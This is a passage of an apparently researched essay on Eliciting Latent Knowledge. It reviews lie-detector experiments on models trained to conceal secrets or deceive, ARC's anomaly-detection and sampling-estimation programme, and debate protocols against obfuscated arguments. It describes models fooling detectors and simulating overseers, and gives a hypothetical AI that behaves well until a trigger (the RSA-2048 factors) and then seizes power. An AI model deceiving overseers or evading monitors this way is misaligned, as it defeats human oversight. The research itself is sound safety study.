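Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The theorem therefore assumes much of what a worried reader might want it to prove. It establishes that an evaluation simulator is always among the agents that pass training, which readers of the ELK report had already seen in the SmartVault example. The indifference condition seems more useful than the conclusion because it identifies what a successful strategy has to avoid.

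The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, saying that no feedback-based strategy depending only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. However, a strategy that judges only behaviour need not be indifferent between two agents that behave identically in training. Both will get the same feedback, but gradient descent may reach one much more easily, because it starts from particular weights and tends to find some solutions before others.

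### What the theorem leaves open

Developers could avoid the indifference by looking inside the model, since two agents can give the same answers but compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods that interpret a model's internals to provide feedback. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme of this general sort, in which a lie detector flags suspicious responses while developers label the training data.

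A model may instead learn to fool the detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that detectors reduced deception only when they caught a large share of the lies, training used responses that the current model had not just generated, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. A detector may also fail to find belief in the first place, as CCS did when it followed Alice's opinion.

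Training might also favour honest agents even if no one inspects their internals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reviews evidence that neural networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. If a language model already has a concept of truth from reading human text, "say what is true" may be a simpler rule to learn than "say what this evaluator would believe". In experiments from 2023, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. ARC's breaker had argued that simplicity could favour the human simulator once the predictor is large enough, so this tendency may not hold for larger models.

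The theorem also gives no probabilities. A strategy that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 would still fail its test, because success would not be certain. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, yet scientists often extrapolate successfully because they have good reasons to prefer some curves. We can't use the theorem to determine whether gradient descent has a similarly good bias toward some agents over others, because that depends on how real networks behave.

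The result is still a point in favour of ELK as a problem. Nobody could prove a result like this about "make AI honest", because ruling out a whole class of methods requires definitions of a method, of success and of what the developers can see. ELK supplies those definitions, so anyone who proposes a strategy can explain which of the theorem's assumptions it breaks, and an outsider can check. But the theorem doesn't show that real training goes wrong. It assumes agents that respond perfectly to every possible change in their environment and divide the world into the same variables as their developers, and no existing system does either.

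### Experiments with planted secrets

In most experiments on ELK, researchers plant the failure themselves, so they know the right answers and can score the results.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 12 datasets and trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes to read the correct answer from the model's activations, and scored each method by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in score between the model's truthful and untruthful answers. For example, if the score had fallen from 0.95 to 0.45, the probe would have brought it back to about 0.90. On questions harder than those it was trained on, the probe recovered 75%.

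So the models still encoded the right answers when they gave wrong ones. The harder questions stood in for questions that overseers can't check, but the researchers knew the answers to those too. The models had also learned to switch between two ways of answering when a name appeared. A human simulator that arose by accident might not represent the truth in such an accessible form.

Later experiments used models that concealed information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Questioning the model and analysing its internals both revealed the word. In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, the models used a fact, such as the user's gender, but denied knowing it when asked. The experimenters chose the secrets, so the models hid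 nothing that the experimenters did not already know.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, 2026) came closer to the hard case with models that look for security flaws in code. These models withhold a flaw when they predict that the overseer doesn't know about it, and report it otherwise. The same pattern makes the human simulator hard to catch. Finke also required the models to remain better than the overseer at finding flaws, because a model that had lost this ability would have no extra knowledge to elicit. The strongest model resisted elicitation much better than earlier models of this kind.

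All these researchers trained a model to give wrong answers or hide something and then tried to recover the truth. In ELK, the developers want honest answers but might get a human simulator anyway. Good methods for recovering secrets would be valuable if that happens, but their success or failure gives us very little evidence about whether it will.

### Whether a lying model believes otherwise

A model trained to state a falsehood may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce certain words in reply to certain questions without any belief either way. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that others had built to test lie detectors, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If they didn't, a lie detector that failed on these models may have had no lies to detect.

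Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. One believes that the user is female. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model reasons that the user is a woman and writes "allée", the feminine form. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does. On questions unlike those in training, the gender models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used their hidden belief 78% of the time. Models that hid their mathematical ability reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

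They then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Lying on instruction | Lying after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
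| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, another AI model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had chosen those models because their reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

When models were told to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. That is encouraging for anyone hoping that knowledge becomes easier to find as models improve, but the table suggests that the trend may not carry over to lying that comes from training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 when a prompt told a model to keep the gender secret, so the training itself seems to have made the lie harder to detect.

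Cooney and colleagues asked whether a detector could ever support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with at least 95% confidence. Suppose someone initially considers a lie and an honest denial equally likely, then uses a detector that correctly classifies 91% of each. If it finds no lie, they can be 91% confident that the denial is honest. If the detector correctly classified only 65% of each, they could be only 65% confident. The strongest single-layer detector that didn't use written reasoning reached 0.91 on lies that a much larger model, GLM 5.1, was instructed to tell.

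They also pointed out that all such tests are circular. To prove that a model is lying, experimenters have to show what it really believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The tests can therefore only use lies that are detectable in some way. ELK's hardest case is a belief that people can't verify by any means they have, so a model with such a belief could never be used in these tests.

### Knowledge that nobody planted

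Some models withhold information they have learned even though no experimenter trained them to do so. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Chinese models that withhold facts about politically sensitive subjects. Using these models removes the worry about planted secrets, although anyone with access to uncensored sources can still check the answers.

Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, used 400 posts by bloggers who had recorded their gender. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer each blogger's gender from the writing and commit to an answer, and it was wrong on about 29% of the posts. In one case, its reasoning leaned towards a male writer but its final answer was "female". They then collected 34 persuasive but wrong answers. For 74% of these, a probe identified the correct gender from the model's activations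 before the model began to reason.

A reader of one of these posts can't check the answer, but the experimenters can, which is roughly what a test of ELK needs. With only 34 cases, though, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The probe was also trained on correct labels, so it shows only that the information was present, not that the model believed it.

Africa and Pfau then trained models on true and false answers of this kind to see whether falsehoods would make them more dishonest elsewhere, and mostly they didn't. On questions about subjects that the Chinese state censors, models trained on true and on false answers changed by the same amount. Training on the 34 persuasive falsehoods had a slightly worse effect on those questions but none on a separate test of lying under pressure. This is fairly good news about one way AI systems might become deceptive. It is less relevant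 to the human simulator, which can answer as its evaluator would without any general tendency to deceive.

Wen and colleagues tested their unsupervised method on a task where language models are far better than people. Five people labelled 100 test examples. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, which shows that consistency is weak evidence of truth. The method elicited the models' ability much better than training on human labels did, because the models already had a clear concept of what the task required. The same method did no better than chance at predicting which poems the researchers preferred when they secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun.

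Another approach, used by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, is to record a model's answer to a neutral question, then put the model under pressure and look for contradictions. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and trained models to recognise their own lies. The chance of ranking a lie above an honest answer rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

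Some of the labels may have been wrong, since a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. The model may also lack access to the causes of its own answers. In one setting, a star marked a wrong option, and the model chose it and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the process that produced the explanation had no information about the star's influence, training the model to confess can't help much, which is a reason to read its internals, as ARC's reporter does, and not just question it. But these lies contradicted answers that the model had given freely, so the overseer could have learned the truth by asking differently.

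Overseers have fewer options when the conversation doesn't contain the evidence. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports that on Liars' Bench, another dataset of lies, detectors did especially badly when judging an answer required information from outside the transcript. This is the nearest equivalent to the last row of the SmartVault table, in which the footage looks perfect but the diamond is gone.

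### Describing a better evaluator

Evaluation-conditioned training tries to use a model's tendency to give answers its evaluator will reward. During training, each prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is. When the model is used, the prompt describes a more reliable evaluator than any described in training. If the model gives whatever answer the described evaluator would reward, and that evaluator can't be fooled, the model should give the true answer.

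*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested this on simple addition. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit sum, and a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether it was correct. If the user was wrong, the model got a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* measured how suggestible the evaluator was. The prompt stated the value of *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and was set to zero for the test.

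Models trained with accurate labels wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels. Three of the nine runs kept the original model's tendency to agree. The test is also easier than it looks, because training already rewarded disagreement with a wrong user whenever *s* was below 1, so the model had to extend a pattern it had seen. The problems were also one-digit additions, which everyone involved could solve.

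The second experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on politically slanted articles, labelled by their slant, and then asked it for an unbiased one. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels, but it had scored 82.0% before this training. There was no hidden fact for the model to report, so the experiment tests the labels more than ELK. In a real ELK case, the model would have to work out what an evaluator who is never fooled would say. It might instead learn what people imagine such an evaluator would say, which would leave out any tampering that people don't understand.

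### What would count as evidence

To find out whether human simulators arise in practice, researchers could train a capable model on honest labels from people who know less than it does, using only questions those people get right. They would then test the model on questions the people get wrong, which would require a separate source of true answers.

Documents with known authors are one source. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tests a way of describing a model's activations in words, uses 849 essays by native speakers of nine languages, blog posts by people of known ages, and prose from known periods. Another model tries to guess the writer's background from the descriptions alone. The paper leaves out any document that states or directly implies the answer.

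Questions with several possible answers would better distinguish a model that is simulating the overseer from one that has made its own mistake. On a yes-or-no question that the overseer gets wrong, any model that is also wrong must give the overseer's answer. With nine languages to choose from, there are eight wrong answers. If readers mistake an Indonesian writer for a Thai one, a model whose errors were spread evenly would answer "Thai" in about one error in eight, so a much higher rate would suggest simulation. But the essay might look Thai to anyone, so the researchers would also need evidence from the activations that the model had identified the writer as Indonesian.

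The model could also fail in a third way. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on comparisons between numbers, and it then sorted political claims by their leaning. That probe hadn't become a human simulator, but researchers who counted only wrong answers couldn't distinguish its failure from a human simulator's.

The human simulator would be a practical danger if models repeated their overseers' particular mistakes while their activations contained the truth, and if more capable models did this more often. If models instead gave true answers across many subjects and training methods, even as their advantage over the overseers grew, developers would have good reason to rely on ordinary training for similar questions. They would have less reason to rely on it for questions about undetectable tampering, because they would have no record to check the answers against.

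## Whether narrower successor problems count as progress

ARC did not solve ELK, and within a year it had started on a different problem. It changed problems several more times, and by 2026 its researchers were estimating the average output of neural networks with random weights, which contain no learned knowledge to elicit. ARC may have divided a hard problem into parts and started with the easiest, or it may have kept moving to whatever it could make progress on until little of the original problem remained.

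### From honest answers to normal reasons

With *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), ARC switched from looking for a reporter to looking for explanations. ARC kept the vault and the predictor, and supposed that nobody had tampered with anything in the training cases. In those cases the footage shows a diamond because light reflects off a stone that stays where it is. If researchers could express this "normal reason" in terms of the predictor's computation, they could check whether it also holds for a new plan. When a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The normal reason no longer applies, so the owner gets a warning.

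This problem still included the undetectable tampering that had defeated ARC's earlier strategies. It no longer required answers to questions in ordinary language, since a detector of this kind can't tell the owner what happened to the diamond, only that the footage looks right for an unfamiliar reason. ARC also hoped to use the detector on a danger outside ELK's focus, an AI that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and turns against people later.

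ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small example set in the game of life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. In the example, scientists can see only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They train a model that reproduces this correlation and find an explanation inside the model, which is that the five cells of a glider occasionally appear by chance and nothing blocks the glider's path. They decide whether a new case involved a glider by checking whether those two things happened.

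However, the explanation also covers how gliders normally arise. If a machine on the grid starts producing them, the detector raises an alarm even when a real glider passes both sensors. Similarly, an AI that stopped a robber with a new kind of defence would look as suspicious as one that faked the footage. ARC conceded that a detector with this flaw "would not constitute a solution to ELK". To fix it, ARC tentatively proposed looking for the latest common cause of several readings. A diamond that the AI has defended still causes both the camera image and the reading from the pressure plate beneath it, whereas a thief who has taken the diamond must fake the two separately.

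### From explanations to heuristic arguments

The plan depended on a definition of "explanation", and ARC spent much of 2022 looking for one. Nobody expects to prove that a complicated predictor's weights make diamonds stay put, so ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which mathematicians use to estimate what they can't prove. For example, a number near *n* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *n*. If whether *n* is prime were independent of whether *n* + 2 is, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln *n*)², which is large enough to suggest that there are infinitely many such pairs. The two aren't quite independent, because if one number is odd so is the other, and anyone who notices this can correct the estimate. ARC called the starting assumption the presumption of independence, and wanted a formal account of when such an argument is good and how to revise it in light of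 new information.

At this step the problem no longer involved the vault and was about mathematical reasoning in general. ARC still had a use for the answer, since it was spending about a third of its research on defining explanations and another third on using them to detect anomalies. The rest of the plan was to find explanations for real models, and ARC thought there was a good chance that no method could do that.

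Another use for heuristic arguments was estimating how often a model does something very rare. Wu and Hilton studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). It matters because an AI could misbehave too rarely for any practical test to reveal it. Former ARC researcher David Matolcsi pointed out in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) that the simple method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that takes more samples from where the rare event is likely and then corrects for this oversampling.

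### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around doing better than random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) motivates this goal with a scheme for training a safe model. Engineers build a catastrophe detector that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They then search for kinds of input on which the detector's average is high, and train the model to bring that average down.

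ARC named two main obstacles. A model cleverer than the detector might fool it, and random sampling is far too slow at measuring the average when catastrophes are rare. The work since 2025 is about measuring the average. ARC mostly set aside the problem of a fooled detector, which is much closer to ELK because a disaster would look acceptable to whoever is checking. This is the largest thing ARC dropped, although it believed its research could eventually deal with both obstacles.

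ARC's example of beating sampling has a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and someone who understands the model's structure knows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

If an event requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it happen once. Knowing that the conditions are independent, we can roughly estimate the event's probability from about a million runs per condition, or three million altogether. This estimate depends almost entirely on independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

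The matching sampling principle is the general conjecture behind this work. Suppose that an estimator may use as much computation as *N* runs of a network. The average of *N* random runs has an expected squared error of *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of the network's output. ARC conjectured that every network has an explanation *π*, not much longer than the list of its parameters, from which an estimator *G* can do at least as well:

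average over *c* of (*G*(*π*, *c*) − *m*(*c*))² ≤ (average over *c* of *V*(*c*)) / *N*

Here *c* is a randomly chosen question about the network and *m*(*c*) is the correct answer. ARC added the questions to close a loophole. If there were only one question, *π* could contain its answer, but a short explanation can't contain the answers to an enormous number of questions.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure, which rules out simply sampling. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no structural connection between those inputs and the rest. ARC has no formal definition of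 "mechanistic" and relies on its own fairly firm opinions about which methods qualify.

The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling, because some networks have no structure to explain. If the output depends on 1,024 cases that behave like coin flips, and there is time to check 512, no method can do much better than checking them. ARC hopes that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have plenty of structure. A more practical version of the principle also requires a second algorithm to find the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of computation, because an explanation is of little use if no one can find it.

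This problem is better posed than ELK because anyone can compare two error figures without having to judge what a model "knows". ARC noted that it previously had no benchmark for when its estimates were good enough.

### Results for wide random networks

ARC's clearest success since then concerns the kind of random network it later used in its 2026 contest. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the numbers in each layer by their cumulants, which are summary statistics that include averages, covariances and higher-order terms measuring how far a distribution departs from a normal one. Their algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a maximum order *K*, without running the network on any input. Its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as the width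 *n* grows, so doubling the width of a very wide network cuts the error eightfold if *K* is 3.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width *n* with a fixed number of layers, reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² by sampling and *n*/ε² with their best algorithm. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*². In experiments on the kind of network used in the contest, at width 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four.

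With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version, *K* = 4, did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most like (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers. By that formula, doubling the layers from four to eight could multiply the error by 2⁴ = 16. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the permitted error shrinks towards zero. Their comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time, on which the algorithms often do worse than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

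The result for rare events is closer to ARC's purpose. Using about as much computation as 5,700 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many random runs would have about a 1% chance of producing even one such event. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small random network to imitate a larger one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

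The method breaks down on trained networks because it tracks only the lowest-order departures from a normal distribution, and training can make a few high-order departures matter a great deal. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the project to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the result is part of the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder.

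A random network of width 256 with four hidden layers has 327,680 weights. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which are trained on simple algorithmic tasks, have only 8 to 1,408 parameters, yet ARC presents them as hard to explain fully. Fully explaining a trained network may be a stricter demand than estimating one average. Still, training clearly adds a difficulty that random networks don't have, and ELK was about trained networks from the start.

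The episode provides some evidence that changing the problem helped. ARC had published the basic method in 2022, but in its original form the method's error would not have shrunk as networks got wider. Two adjustments fixed this, and ARC says it found them only because it had made sampling the standard to beat. The weakness was easy to miss while the goal was just to give good heuristic arguments.

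### Matolcsi's doubts and ARC's replies

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt the programme. In posts in 2025, he put the chance that the ambitious version of the programme would work at about zero, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. ARC drew attention to the posts on its website.

His greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people did, and the weights contain no further explanation. But once researchers accept some behaviour as a brute fact about the data, they need a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, which would defeat the purpose. He also feared that the search for explanations would focus on the wrong things. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the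 Earth, but has never connected the two, an algorithm that rewards good explanations might end up rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity.

The same worry applies to ARC's example of three independent conditions. Matolcsi imagined a model that turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, each of which occurs in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three will coincide in about 8 prompts in a trillion if the properties are independent, but in 2 prompts in 10,000, or 25 million times as often, if they always occur together. People who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, and studying the model may not reveal that correlation because it comes from how people behave.

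Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, expected an anomaly detector to raise constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. His colleagues thought only much stranger events would set it off. He doubted that the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm or even an idea of what one would look like. He also thought that an AI that had always sought power would, in a sense, be acting for its usual reason when it finally betrayed people.

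One ARC researcher replied that, regardless of either application, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that applied convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network would be. The researcher considered this the best case for the work. Matolcsi asked for an example that avoided the problem of brute facts. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem, and that ARC should do some work on it in parallel.

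Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. He said that when Matolcsi wrote, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as how many pawns a queen is worth in chess, but that it now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, ARC's methods should be able to estimate how much losing its queen reduces a chess-playing network's chances of winning, more accurately than playing out games would. ARC would still accept facts about outside data without explanation, but it prefers simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no reasonable learning method would adopt it as a basic fact.

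Christiano also thought that ARC no longer had to decide which facts deserve an explanation. The explanation describes the structure the model has learned, and the estimator handles unstructured details by using more computation. On paper, this answers the objection about Newton. But he acknowledged that these changes make the programme look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC's main success so far is on random networks, which contain no learned structure to explain, so it can't show whether he is right.

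Matolcsi raised another objection that bears on whether ARC has drifted. Suppose that an AI plans to behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, and then to seize power. No realistic set of test inputs will include the factors, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of catastrophe will be astronomically small, and training the AI to lower it will have no effect. One could try to extract the AI's own estimate of when the signal will come, but extracting beliefs that a model would conceal is more or less ELK again. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases. If Matolcsi is right, ARC's successor problems postponed the hard part of ELK but did not reduce it.

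### Obfuscated arguments

Research on AI debate is a useful comparison because it did answer a narrower problem. In the relevant form of debate, two AI systems break their argument into smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one of them. The early theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would reveal anything a model knows, which is close to the aim of ELK a year later. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. One way to do this is to keep adding claims that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right, but have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. With enough such claims, the debater has plenty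 of false ones to build on but doesn't know which they are.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration also uses RSA-2048. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number has prime factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors lie. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because nearly every small range contains no factor. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge, who could see that searching for factors is much harder than checking the test. They thought their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest arguments.

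The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can also be long and fragile. An argument that depends on every one of 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, has only a 37% chance of being sound. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They believed many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

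### What the prover-estimator protocol achieves

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues changed the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the hidden error. A prover breaks the question into *q* smaller claims. An estimator gives a probability for each, and the prover picks one and bets on whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until a person can judge what is left. The prover gains only if it bets in the right direction, and its gain is proportional to the estimator's error.

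Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one claim and will probably pick a true one, in which case the estimator is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover hides an error in the same way in the next round, the estimator is wrong by about 0.01. Hiding an error from both sides therefore gains the prover very little.

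The main theorem has two parts. First, whatever the prover does, some estimator can keep the prover's average gains low while using only moderately more computation than the prover. Second, an honest prover can always earn a certain minimum payoff if it can answer every smaller question and the argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs every one of 100 steps has a *ρ* of 100, because in the worst case their chances of error add up.

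If the honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it along with the dishonest ones, so the judge loses a correct answer but does not accept a false one. The protocol can also require a lot of computation. The estimator's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of claims per round, and this factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ for an argument *d* levels deep, which is only 1/4,096 when *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5. The estimator has to be very accurate to stop a dishonest prover from earning as much, and its computation grows with the square of the accuracy.

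An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. Three researchers who joined the paper as coauthors found the error and fixed it by using each claim's overall probability instead. They could show exactly what had failed because the protocol and its aim were precise.

Barnes was impressed by the result but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In her view, it did not solve the examples from 2020. She and Christiano had asked how to tell whether a long, fragile argument is honest or dishonest, and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring both kinds. The protocol in effect gives a precise form to the exception they had already allowed for robust arguments. This still goes beyond their work, which gave no rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power would win.

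### Telling progress from drift

The clearest test of a successor problem is how much of the original would remain unsolved if someone solved the successor. A detector that caught every case of tampering and accepted unusual but honest defences would leave very little of ELK unsolved. A complete solution to the matching sampling principle would leave much more, because a faked vault could still fool the catastrophe detector. ARC's problems became easier to judge over these years, but they also moved further from the original question about the diamond.

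The successor problems are still connected to the original one, since ARC expects that the explanations behind its estimates could also serve to detect anomalies. Using them that way requires an algorithm that nobody has. One way to test such a connection is to ask for a specific use and check whether the successor problem leaves out something that use requires. In Matolcsi's exchange with the ARC researcher, the successor problem did leave out something required.

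A successor also deserves more credit if it keeps the case that made the original problem hard. Prover-estimator debate still covers arguments with an error that neither side can find, but it excludes honest arguments that are fragile, so its limitation is clear. Studying random networks leaves out the hard case, because a network would acquire a hidden belief or a plan to deceive through training. Starting with random networks is sensible only if the methods later extend to trained ones.

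Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that ARC would discover some practical technique while pursuing goals it would never reach, and that people should then judge its results by the ordinary standards of research on how neural networks work. A useful by-product like this would be a good reason to fund the research, but it would not bring ELK closer to a solution.

For debate, much now depends on how often honest arguments are stable in practice, which people can investigate by experiment. Someone discussing the protocol suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't obvious what independent evidence for that would look like, and without it an argument is unlikely to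 be stable.

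## Whether the value can be judged afterwards

ARC posed ELK in December 2021, and de Blanc described ontological crises ten years earlier, so both problems have had time to produce visible effects. People still disagree about how much good they have done. Part of the disagreement is about facts that nobody seems to have collected, such as what became of the people who entered ARC's contest. The rest is about what would have happened if nobody had posed the problems, which better records can't fully settle.

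### A procedure

Someone who wanted to judge a problem fairly could go through four steps:

1. Turn each claimed benefit into something observable.
2. Trace who used the problem, and what they did with it.
3. Estimate what those people would have done without it.
4. Subtract the costs, including the other work that people gave up.

A lot depends on what the claim is taken to mean. "ELK brought people into alignment" might mean that the contest drew 197 entries, which is on record, or that many of the entrants were still doing alignment research years later, which isn't. If the organisers announced a purpose in advance, the fairest test is whether the contest achieved it. Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, so the test is whether ARC hired anyone it would otherwise have missed.

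The third step is the hardest, but comparisons help. Between 2017 and 2019, an earlier prize for good work on any alignment topic drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds. ARC's ELK contest drew 197, but the field had grown a great deal by then, so having a stated problem may explain only part of the difference. The later contest on goal misgeneralisation and shutdown drew 118 entries, although its organisers thought nobody had yet stated those problems well. People could also enter ARC's contest more than once. The first 30 proposals came from 25 people, and if that ratio held, the 197 came from about 164. The advantage of a well-posed problem may therefore be fairly small, at least in the number of people it draws.

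Karnofsky estimated that his own entry took 20 to 30 hours. If that was typical, the entries took about 4,000 to 6,000 hours in all. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues later paid experienced researchers, that time was worth roughly $600,000 to $900,000. Adding the prize money would count some of those hours twice, because entrants received it in return for them. The estimate is probably too high, since many entrants were beginners and Karnofsky said that a good amount of his own time felt like leisure. But it leaves out whatever the field lost because people worked on ELK instead of something else.

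### What each kind of evidence can show

Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they measure attention better than use. Three papers from 2026 depend on ELK to different degrees. Friedl and colleagues defined ELK and proved a theorem about it, so their paper would not exist without the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses ARC's two reporters to explain the purpose of its method, but someone could have run the same experiments and described them differently. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, a study of how a video model represents actions and their outcomes, mentions ELK in its survey of related work as a field that looks for patterns in a model's activations that track the truth, and cites Burns and colleagues for this rather than ARC.

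The fourth paper gets the history wrong. In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote that Mallen and colleagues formally introduced ELK in 2023 and proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). ARC had posed the problem two years earlier, and Burns and colleagues proposed CCS. Anyone counting references to ARC's report would miss papers that credit ELK to someone else. But counting every paper with "eliciting latent knowledge" in its title would wrongly include *MechELK*, whose method needs the correct answer in advance, when ELK was hard because that answer isn't available. The method finds the relevant part of the model by comparing its activations on the correct answer with its activations on wrong ones, so an owner whose diamond may have vanished behind undetectable tampering couldn't use it.

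A better test than counting is to imagine removing the problem from each paper and ask what would be left. This requires reading the papers and using judgment.

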